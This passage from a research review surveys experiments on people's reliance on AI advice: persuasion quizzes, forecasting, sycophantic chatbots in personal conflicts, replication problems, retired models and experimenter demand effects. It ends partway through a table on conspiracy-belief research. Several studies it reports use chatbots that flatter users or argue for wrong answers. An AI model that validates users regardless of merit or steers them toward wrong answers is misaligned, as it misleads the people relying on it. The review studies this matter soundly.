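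In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested AI as a persuader. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which mixed forecasts with trivia and questions about illusions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

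People chose the answer Claude argued for in 89% of cases when that answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. The people Claude tried to persuade were more accurate than people working alone when it argued for the right answer, and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one. These percentages pool all three kinds of question, so Claude's effect on forecasts alone may have been larger or smaller. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

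### Invented cities

Some forecasting tasks use invented outcomes, including two stylised problems among Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks. Another example is the "City Manager Game" in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), in which 69 students ran an imaginary city as coursework. In one round, they read about past grant programmes, forecast the number of applications to a new one, saw some advice and forecast again. Labels attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but Liu and Sinchaisri had fixed all the numbers beforehand.

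When students saw a single recommendation, they gave it an estimated weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if it came from the city's AI and 0.55 if it came from the personal AI or the human expert. Those estimates count rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the student's first forecast. Averaging each student's own weights instead gives 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, so the labels may have had no effect.

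With both AI systems on screen, the weights were 0.35 on the student's first forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Liu and Sinchaisri used this set-up to test whether one adviser could cancel another's error. Suppose the true answer is 500 and the personal AI says 560. The city's AI then says 440, so that the average of the two is exactly right. A student who first guessed 600 and used the weights above would still finish at

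0.35 × 600 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560 = 530.

The average error was 24.9 with offsetting advice and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In other rounds, students had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in about half the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 students never saw it in ten such rounds, and three saw it every time. Fatigue may have contributed to the lower rate with longer codes, since the codes grew longer as the game went on. Still, an experiment that shows everyone the advice would miss these differences in who sees it.

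Liu and Sinchaisri could construct offsetting advice only because they already knew the answers. Invented questions are useful for studying how people combine advice because the researcher can set each adviser's error exactly. But like planted errors, they can't show whether consulting an AI helps overall. Testing that requires real questions, and the result depends on how good AI was at the time of the study.

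### How good AI forecasters are now

Earlier work cited by Schoenegger and colleagues found that in 2023, GPT-4 did not forecast significantly better than a strategy that used no information. By October 2025, language models were beating the median member of the public on ForecastBench, a standing comparison of human and AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed.

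In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

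Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July finding in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. A better objection is that two forecasters can tie on the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price by copying that price. *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the price they were shown.

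The winning systems are mostly specialised. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems, but still well ahead of most of their users. He also lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens, as an open challenge. Many personal questions are conditional, such as whether someone will be happier if they move to another city.

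### When following the AI pays

An experiment with an old model can still show how far people follow advice, but it can no longer show whether following it is a mistake. Suppose a person's forecasts typically miss by 10 units and an AI's by 20, and that their errors are independent and have no consistent direction. The best weight on the AI is then

10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2.

If a newer AI typically misses by 5 units, the best weight becomes 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.2, near the low end of what people usually give, would be weighting the old AI correctly but missing most of the reduction in error the new one could provide. Their typical error with the new AI would be about 8.1 units, compared with 4.5 at a weight of 0.8. With the old AI, a weight of 0.8 would have raised their typical error to 16.

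People seem to reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their first judgment, and kept a correct judgment 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people who opened the chat mostly gave its answer when it was wrong. Many of Berger and colleagues' participants were making judgments in their own profession, and the AI mostly gave them a verdict without a conversation.

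How much people should defer to automated forecasts also depends on the question. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short, while people's adjustments helped in stable markets over longer horizons.

### Shared advice and similar errors

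Advice that makes each person more accurate can make a group less so. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, and people who consult the same AI may all miss in the same direction. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

squared error of the average / squared error of one forecaster = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*.

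With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 53% of the squared error. With a correlation of 0.77, it removes 15%.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research and concludes that the three models amount to a single noisy oracle. But the measure exaggerates how alike the models are. If one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, they never agree, yet their errors correlate perfectly, because both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. A fair comparison would need human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions.

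Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers. They also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for that, the shift towards the models' answers was no longer significant (p = 0.36). This is weak evidence that people had not absorbed the errors, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the "after" forecasts date from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old.

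In the 2023 experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues compared the groups' medians as a test of collective accuracy. Without the bitcoin question, the bad assistant's users had smaller errors on average than the weak model's users (0.47 against 0.67), but their group median did worse (0.28 against 0.15). The bad assistant tended to guess high, which may have pushed its users' forecasts in the same direction. The good assistant's group median did slightly better than the weak model's, at 0.11. The evidence is fragile, because including the bitcoin question puts the bad assistant's group ahead. It is also unclear whether Schoenegger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast or took the median of its members' errors, and opposite errors can cancel only in a median forecast.

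An organisation can avoid the problem by asking people for their judgment before they see the AI's. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. Some of that gain may come from the second person, who broke ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Someone using a chatbot at home has no second person, but can still write down a forecast before asking.

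## How well the findings have replicated

Only one team has run each of the experiments described so far, usually with one or two AI models. If another team repeated Batista and Griffiths' number game and got a different result, the psychological effect behind the game might be unreliable. Even if the effect is real, the original result with the chatbot might have been luck, or the new team's AI model might behave differently from GPT-5.1. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how reliably the original task produces the effect without AI, and to repeat the AI version on the same model and on others.

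Single experiments in the social and behavioural sciences often fail to replicate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites large projects from 2026 in which only about half of published claims held up when researchers tested them on new data, and the new effects were typically less than half as large as the originals. In other projects, researchers who reanalysed the original data in their own way reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. Results that hold up under reanalysis aren't noticeably more likely to hold up when tested on new people.

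For this reason the guidelines set a threshold of p < .005, instead of the usual .05, for treating a new claim about AI's effects as established. The depolarisation that Conlon and Schwardmann found meets this threshold, as does the gap between random triples and the default chatbot in the number game (both p < .001). The number game's preregistered comparison between the default and disconfirming chatbots does not (p = .043), nor does the larger depolarisation among weekly AI users (p = .02). Bo and colleagues' result meets it (p = .003), but they tested only 24 students. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so a repeat of their study would probably find a narrower gap between the two chatbots.

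Repeating the number game would be cheap, at $1.10 per participant. If the true gap between random triples and the default chatbot is half the reported 23.6 points, a team would need about 160 people per group, costing about $350 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. If the true gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots is also half the reported one, the same chance of detecting it would require about 840 people per group and cost less than $2,000.

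### The original tasks

The main behavioural finding from Wason's task is that people mostly test cases they expect to fit their rule, and this has held up in the later studies that Klayman and Ha list. Success rates are much less stable. In Wason's own experiment, 21% of people got the rule right at their first announcement and 72% eventually did. People did much better in Tweney and colleagues' version, which used two rules.

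Language models also did better when Jhaveri and colleagues told them to consider opposites or look for two rules, but this doesn't replicate the human result. The models got feedback on their triples but not on their guesses, whereas Wason told his students when a guess was wrong. The starting triple can also differ. An example in the models' instructions starts from 12, −36, −36, which already rules out "increasing by two", but someone who starts from 2-4-6 has to discover that this rule is wrong.

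Batista and Griffiths' result doesn't depend much on this replication record, because their volunteers couldn't choose what to test. Even if people test hypotheses well, a chatbot that selects one-sided examples could still mislead them.

Economists disagree about whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Conlon and Schwardmann say only that people "sometimes" do, citing three papers from 2011 to 2022, and other economists have failed to find the difference. If it is real, it could help explain why people believe a chatbot that tells them they were right in a quarrel. But one-sided information can produce the same result in people who treat good and bad news alike, so the effects of sycophancy don't depend on whether the difference is real.

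The finding that people underweight advice has replicated better, at least for numerical estimates, where the average weight they give it is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. People also seem to underweight some AI advice, as in the decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, but not the advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

Such comparisons are rough because researchers measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It found three competing conceptions of appropriate reliance and no agreed set of measures. Seven studies used a simulated AI, and 20 used novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Without common measures, researchers can't tell whether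 these results differ because some attempts worked better than others or because the studies measured reliance differently.

Studies that use the Cognitive Reflection Test tend to repeat the same few familiar questions. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, this weakens the claim that a right answer shows someone overriding a tempting intuition. A person who remembers that the ball costs five cents in the bat-and-ball question will reject an AI's answer of "ten cents" without any reasoning. Shaw and Nave used an adapted version of the test, and people without AI or a bonus scored about the same in two of their experiments (45.8% and 42.4%). But if the questions become more widely known, later replications could find less harm from wrong AI advice even if people haven't become more careful with AI.

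### Repeats of the AI experiments

The table shows to what extent researchers have repeated the main AI experiments. It counts repeats by the same team, even if the team changed some details.

| Study | Same team | Another team | More than one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, number game | No | None known | No |
| Shaw and Nave, trick questions | Yes, three experiments | None known, but related results | No |
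| Marcoccia and colleagues, film questions | Yes, five experiments | None known | No |
| Jones and colleagues, two-choice questions | Yes, four experiments | None known | Yes |
| Bo and colleagues, faulty prediction models | No | None known | No |
| Rathje and colleagues, political attitudes | Yes, three experiments | One result tested, not found | Yes, four models |
| Cheng and colleagues, personal conflicts | Yes, three experiments | None known, but related results | No |
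| Conlon and Schwardmann, 30 decisions | No | None known | Yes, two models |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, forecasts | No | None known | No |

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the number game or of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Marcoccia et al. and Jones et al. did find something like cognitive surrender, using different tasks and AI models from Shaw and Nave's. Their results support the general claim that people often accept wrong AI answers, but can't confirm the 80% figure.

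Jones and colleagues' work also shows how a consistent effect can look like a failed replication. In their first three experiments, they gave participants a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion and compared the scores with how often the chatbot persuaded them. The relationship was positive and about equally strong each time, but it was statistically significant only in the third experiment, so a count of significant results would show one success and two failures. When they pooled all three experiments, the relationship was significant.

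An overlapping team has partly tested the personal-conflict results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2,610 people recruited through Prolific to discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Everyone used the same chatbot and only the warning label above the chat varied, so the experiment couldn't retest whether sycophancy makes people feel more in the right. Warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but didn't detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also didn't reduce overconfidence in political discussions.

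*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which also shares authors with Cheng and colleagues' paper, challenges that paper's findings more directly. In one study, 1,099 people used either a sycophantic or a neutral AI to think through interpersonal conflicts. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues had compared sycophantic AI with a disapproving one, so the newer result is some evidence that part of their effect came from the disapproval. It isn't decisive, because blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise.

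The same paper also failed to replicate Rathje and colleagues' finding that one short political chat with a sycophantic AI made people more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. After three weeks of conversations about personal problems, people with the sycophantic AI were not significantly more inclined to do this than people with the neutral AI (0.06 SD, p = .263). The effect might fade, it might require a political topic, or it might have been partly due to the comparison group. The two studies differ too much for the second to show that the first was wrong, but the failed replication is a reason not to rely on the original finding yet.

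In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, another team (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between confidence and competence in moral reasoning with a sycophantic AI. Their finding agrees with the broad worry behind the number game, but they used a different task and measured different outcomes.

No one has separately repeated Conlon and Schwardmann's study, but its 30 tasks work a little like 30 small replications with the same design. A wording error in the task about carbon offsets apparently led people to answer backwards, so that those who valued an offset less gave higher numbers. The mistake would have ruined a study with only that task, but it did not change the conclusions from all 30.

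### Models that change or disappear

A psychologist can still use Wason's 1960 instructions. Someone who wants to repeat an experiment with a commercial chatbot may find that the company has withdrawn the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of OpenAI's list give the dates on which models leave its API, the service through which researchers connect their own software to a model:

| Model | Used by | Shutdown date |
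|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Jones and colleagues, third experiment | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 chat version | Batista and Griffiths | 23 July 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Rathje and colleagues, second experiment; Jones and colleagues, fourth | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, last versions | Shaw and Nave; Cheng and colleagues; Conlon and Schwardmann, half of conversations | 14 January 2027 |

The model Batista and Griffiths used became unavailable about five months after their paper came out. Jones and colleagues' third experiment used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had removed from the API more than a year before the paper appeared in November 2026, so no reader could have repeated the experiment exactly. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and at least three months for specialised ones such as the GPT-5.1 chat version, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Recruiting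 participants and getting ethical approval can easily take longer than that.

A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that made its answers easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation. Such a change could affect results, because Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that fluent wording stops people from saying "I don't know". An experiment running that week could have had one treatment on Wednesday and another on Friday. Some labels, such as "chat-latest", are meant to switch from one version to another. OpenAI updated that label on 7 October 2026, and a researcher who used it would have to work out afterwards which participants had talked to which version.

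The guidelines therefore tell researchers to keep to one exact model version where they can, record its settings and prompts, and check for changes during the study. Using an open-weight model largely solves the problem of models being withdrawn, because anyone can download and keep a copy. But most of the public uses commercial assistants, so a researcher who chooses an open-weight model may be studying one that few people use.

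Results can also depend on instructions that users don't see. A company writes these for its deployed assistant, while researchers who use the API usually write their own. The instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues adapted from Cheng and colleagues require the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and forbid it to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asks about it. Another team might also say it was testing sycophancy but leave out the second rule. Its chatbot might then recommend a friendly phone call, and the team might find no drop in participants' willingness to make up.

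To make a neutral chatbot for the three-week study, researchers had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second request to remove any remaining validation. This chatbot was probably less affirming than an ordinary assistant, so it provides a clean comparison for testing a theory of sycophancy but poorly represents what people use at home.

If a replication on a new model finds no effect, the original result could have been a fluke, or the new chatbot could behave differently from the old one. Researchers can often tell which by testing the chatbot before they recruit anyone. In its first replies to pre-written opening messages, Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning, compared with 29 points over whole conversations. For their more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 66 points in first replies and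 59 over whole conversations. First replies are therefore a reasonable guide to how the chatbot will behave, and tasks with more supportive first replies also showed less depolarisation. For the number game, researchers could send a new model the hundred most common guesses and count how many of its triples fit them. If few do, the model no longer supplies the one-sided evidence that Batista and Griffiths' theory is about.

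### AI-written answers and bots

Even with a stable chatbot, a repeat may go wrong because some of the participants aren't answering for themselves. People who do online studies for money can paste the questions into an AI, and someone could program a bot to complete the whole study. How common this is in the experiments above is unknown. What their authors report is how many people failed quality checks:

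| Study | Check | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Four or more wrong answers to attention or comprehension questions | 13.6% |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful*, first study | Failed attention checks | 9.9% |
| The same paper, second study | Failed attention checks | 2.3% |

The last two figures come from the same team and the same website, so the rate evidently varies a lot between studies. None of these figures measures AI use. Attention checks catch people who don't read the question, so a careless person who hands the work to an AI may become harder to detect, because the language model does read it.

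The effect on the results depends on who cheats. If 10% of every group are bots that give the same mixture of answers whatever the condition, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 18. Cheating in only one group is worse. People in a no-AI control have more reason to open a chatbot in another window than people who already have one on the screen. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 45.8% of answers without AI were right. Suppose that 10% of those answers secretly came from an AI that is right 96% of the time, as ChatGPT-4 was on similar questions in 2023. The accuracy of the honest answers would then be

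(45.8 − 0.1 × 96) / 0.9 = 40.2%.

Against this corrected baseline, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 9 points instead of 14, and right advice raised it by 31 instead of 25. So a fairly small amount of hidden AI use could make an assistant look considerably more harmful than it is. The 10% figure is invented, and there is no sign of hidden AI use in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but their accuracy scores alone couldn't rule it out.

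The guidelines recommend recording how long people spend on each question and what they do on the page, and flagging very fast completions, identical answers and multiple participants sharing an IP address. They also suggest using screen recordings or browser extensions to check whether the control group used AI. Both methods are intrusive, and people who agree to them may not be typical. Researchers should decide beforehand whom to exclude, then report the results with and without those people so that readers can see whether the effect depends on the exclusions.

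Studies with live chats have an advantage here because researchers can read what each participant wrote. But bonuses can weaken that advantage. Conlon and Schwardmann gave a bonus to the half of participants whose conversations an AI model scored as most engaged and on topic. This probably discouraged one-word replies, but it also gave participants in a hurry a reason to have another chatbot write their messages.

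### Repeating a result in one kind of setting

Successful replications of Wason's task would show that the puzzle is hard for people, but not how often people make errors in real work, such as a mechanic misdiagnosing a car.

People preferred sycophantic AI in both the political chats and the personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. One alternative was neutral, so the preference isn't only a dislike of being contradicted. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were working on economic decisions, slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two chatbots, though even that one mostly agreed with them. Repeating the studies with personal problems therefore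 wouldn't show which chatbot people prefer for tasks such as estimating a tax bill.

How little exact repeats can help is easy to calculate. Suppose that an effect's true size varies between settings with an SD of 0.15, and that a single study measures the effect in its own setting with a typical error of 0.10. Someone who uses that study to predict the effect in a new setting will typically be wrong by

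√(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.23.

The error in predicting the effect in a new setting includes 0.15 because the study's setting may be unusual and another 0.15 because the new setting may be. Ten exact repeats of the study cut the measurement error to about 0.03 but reduce the typical error of the prediction only to 0.21. Ten studies in ten different settings, with the same total number of participants, would reduce it to 0.16.

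## Whether participants give the answers they think are wanted

A result can replicate every time and still be misleading if participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and give that answer. For example, someone who describes a quarrel to an approving chatbot and then rates how far they were in the right may work out that the study is about flattery and raise their rating to please the researcher. This demand effect wouldn't happen at home, where there is no researcher.

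### What a demand effect requires

*Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, by Corneille and Lush, traces the worry to the psychologist Martin Orne. In 1962 he defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues could include campus rumours and the wording of the recruitment notice. Orne had noticed that people would carry on with boring and unpleasant tasks because an experimenter asked them to, and he concluded that most participants want to be "good subjects" who help science. He also remarked that anyone who takes the same test twice, with something in between, realises that the researcher expects a change. In many chatbot studies, participants rate something, talk to the chatbot and then rate the same thing again.

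For a demand effect to occur, participants must guess the study's aim, want to help, and be able to adjust their answers in the right direction. Adjusting is hard because most participants see only one condition. Someone in Cheng and colleagues' live chat met one chatbot and couldn't know whether other participants' chatbots were more or less approving. Some outcomes are also easier to adjust than others. A volunteer in Batista and Griffiths' number game could easily move a confidence slider to please the researchers, but wanting to please them wouldn't be enough to find the hidden rule.

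Corneille and Lush argue that cues can change what people experience, so a participant who expects a supportive chat to make them surer may come to feel surer without faking it.

Demand doesn't always bias a treatment effect. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break down the observed difference between two groups as

observed effect = true effect + demand shift in the treated group − demand shift in the control group.

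If participants in both groups shift their answers equally toward what they think the researcher wants, the shifts cancel when the groups are compared. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the treatment itself may reveal the study's aim. In one example, people decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Without guessing at the aim, they would give $4 whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. If the stranger knows, participants infer that the researcher wants generosity, and they give $5. If the stranger doesn't know, they infer that the researcher wants selfishness, and they give nothing. The study then reports a $5 effect when the true effect is zero.

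### How large demand effects usually are

To test whether participants give the answers they think are wanted, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told randomly chosen participants what a study was for. They repeated five political science designs with over 12,000 people. One tested whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their party, and another whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. Without being told the hypothesis, a third of participants picked it from a list of six or seven. Telling people raised that share but didn't increase the treatment effects.

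Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid jobs, the bonus increased the effect of a country being a democracy by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some participants can evidently produce the wanted result when they are paid to, but knowing the aim wasn't enough.

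This evidence is weaker than a sample of 12,000 would normally provide, because many participants missed the information. In the first survey, explicitly stating the hypothesis raised the share of participants who later picked it by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other. If the effect had been 10 points larger among these newly informed participants, the average effect would have risen by less than two points. Other participants might have guessed the aim without being told and been giving the answers they thought were wanted from the start. Mummolo and Peterson checked this and found that people who had guessed the aim of one experiment showed an effect about six points larger in the next, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real and entirely due to participants giving the answers they thought were wanted, it would inflate an average effect of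 18 points to about 21.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how much participants change their behaviour when told what researchers expect or want. About 19,000 people did one of eleven standard tasks online, such as sharing money or making a risky investment. Some read a weak hint that the researchers expected participants shown these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between those two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it could have been due to chance. Others read that they would do the researchers a favour by doing more, or less, and the gap between them averaged 0.6 standard deviations. People will change their answers a good deal if a researcher asks them to outright, but researchers seldom make such requests.

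Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, repeated the weak hint on Prolific, the platform used by both Batista and Griffiths and Conlon and Schwardmann. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Among those who read that the researchers expected generosity, 57% took this to be the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those who read no hint. Those who read the hint gave 35 cents on average and those who didn't gave 32, a difference that could be due to chance. Far more people understood the hint than in Mummolo and Peterson's first survey, but it still had little effect. From this and two other experiments, with a total of 2,252 people, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects above 0.2 SD are unlikely in such tasks.

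The evidence from psychology as a whole is less comforting. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied what participants knew or believed about the hypothesis, and found that these cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (SD) on average. They would expect the effect in a new study to fall between 0.89 SD towards the hypothesis and 0.46 SD against it, so these cues could create a false result or hide a real one. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment in which keen players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to gaming.

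Corneille and Lush describe how Doyen and colleagues replicated a famous study in which cues about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly. In the replication, participants walked slower or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected. Asking participants afterwards whether they had guessed the aim isn't a reliable safeguard. In a study by Nichols and Maner, participants learned the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed at the end.

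Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested students in person. Effects were smaller online, where no experimenter is present to reveal which answers are wanted, which suggests that the problem is less serious for the chatbot experiments. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews recent evidence and concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to address it. This seems right for short online games with small stakes. A post on the World Bank's blog expresses doubt that it applies to field trials, where participants may have met the staff several times and may think that their answers affect what they receive later. A chatbot study that lasts for weeks could be more like a field trial than a five-minute puzzle is.

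### Putting bounds on demand

Researchers can account for demand effects without knowing their exact size by encouraging some participants to answer lower and others higher, then measuring how far the answers move. In the invented study below, people rate their confidence from 0 to 100, either after talking to a chatbot or without using AI. In each group, the researchers tell some participants that they expect lower ratings than usual and tell others that they expect higher ones.

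| Average confidence | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI control | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Chatbot | 53 | 56 | 59 |

Without a push, the effect is 56 − 50 = 6. The smallest effect that demand could be concealing sets the lowest chatbot figure against the highest control figure, and the largest does the reverse:

smallest = 53 − 52 = 1

largest = 59 − 48 = 11.

Demand effects could therefore account for most of the six points, or could be masking an effect nearly twice as large. Either way, the chatbot raises confidence. With real data, the researchers would have to widen the range to allow for sampling error.

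The method assumes that each group's natural answer, the one people would give if they weren't trying to please the researcher, lies between the two pushed answers. Each push must therefore be stronger than any hint already in the study. Suppose the chatbot group's natural average is 50, the same as the control group's, but something in the conversation makes it obvious that the researchers want high ratings. A mild push downwards might bring the average only to 53. The bounds would then wrongly exclude the true effect, which is zero.

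The bounds can also fail if many people do the opposite of what the researcher wants. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth checked for this by having people do a task twice, once with a push and once without. According to the World Bank post, about 5% moved against the push.

The range from 1 to 11 is pessimistic because it allows demand to raise answers in one group while lowering them in the other. Pushing both groups the same way gives a much narrower range, from 53 − 48 = 5 to 59 − 52 = 7. When de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth pushed both groups the same way in a study of performance pay, every estimate stayed within 10% of the ordinary estimate.

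Their average gap of 0.13 SD gives a rough idea of which chatbot results demand could explain, though none of their tasks involved a chatbot. If two groups each shifted by that much in opposite directions, demand could distort the difference between them by up to 0.26 SD. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the effect on feeling in the right was about 0.6 SD, so at least 0.34 SD would remain. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was about 0.26 SD and could disappear. In the number game, 0.13 SD is about three points of confidence, which is over half of the rise with the default chatbot but small compared with the fall of 56.8 points with random triples.

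### What changes when a chatbot is involved

In most survey experiments, participants have to infer the hypothesis from a few lines of text. A chatbot can make it much more obvious, for example by spending several minutes suggesting that they should apologise. Participants who use a different chatbot, or none, don't get the same hint. They may therefore adjust their answers by a different amount to match what they think is wanted, and comparing the groups may not remove this bias.

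Much of what looks like obedience would happen at home as well, though. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an employee's response to a bonus may include a response to what the boss seems to want, and researchers interested in the total effect of bonuses should count that. Similarly, someone may give up a correct answer because they think ChatGPT knows better or because contradicting it feels rude. This deference to the AI is part of the effect under study, and only the part of the response that depends on a researcher's presence is a demand effect.

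Researchers could separate demand effects from deference or persuasion by keeping the chatbot the same and varying what they tell participants they expect. Ratings that follow the stated expectations would indicate demand effects, while ratings that follow only the chatbot would make deference or persuasion more likely. In the number game, this would require four groups: for each of two chatbots, one group would be told that the researchers expect higher ratings and another that they expect lower ones. About 930 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.13 SD difference between the two instructions. At $1.10 per person, the four groups would cost about $4,100. Bonuses for right answers also help, because participants who give a wrong answer to please the researcher lose the bonus. A stricter check would be to measure whether participants take an action outside the study that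 requires money or effort.

Suspicion could bias results the other way. Experienced volunteers may know that researchers plant errors, and someone who thinks a study is about gullibility may reject advice they would have accepted from the same assistant at home. The results would then understate how much people rely on AI. But suspicion can't have protected many people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where those who opened the chat mostly followed the AI's answers even though half were wrong.

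Some researchers also pay people to engage with the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's bonus for engaged conversations didn't depend on the final choice, but it may have led participants to think the chatbot was worth listening to. They might then have moved away from their first leaning to show that they had listened, which would look like depolarisation.

The results make this unlikely as the main explanation. The same bonus applied to conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot, and choices hardly converged after those. Conlon and Schwardmann also kept participants unaware that the chatbots differed in sycophancy. Anyone who guessed that the study was about flattery would probably have expected polarisation, as most of the surveyed experts did. To please the researchers, they would then have moved further towards their first leaning, but on average people moved away from it.

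### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had them discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 SD in one experiment and 1.15 SD in another, and the effect was still there two months later. These are very large effects for a short conversation about a belief that supposedly resists evidence. The researchers had presented the AI as neutral, so participants might have deferred to it because it seemed impartial, or they might have given way because the conversation made the wanted answer obvious.

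Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations on 2,193 American adults in two experiments. Participants described a theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI condensed this into a short statement. They rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the procedure at a time:

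| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Baseline, close to the 2024 procedure | 10.9 |
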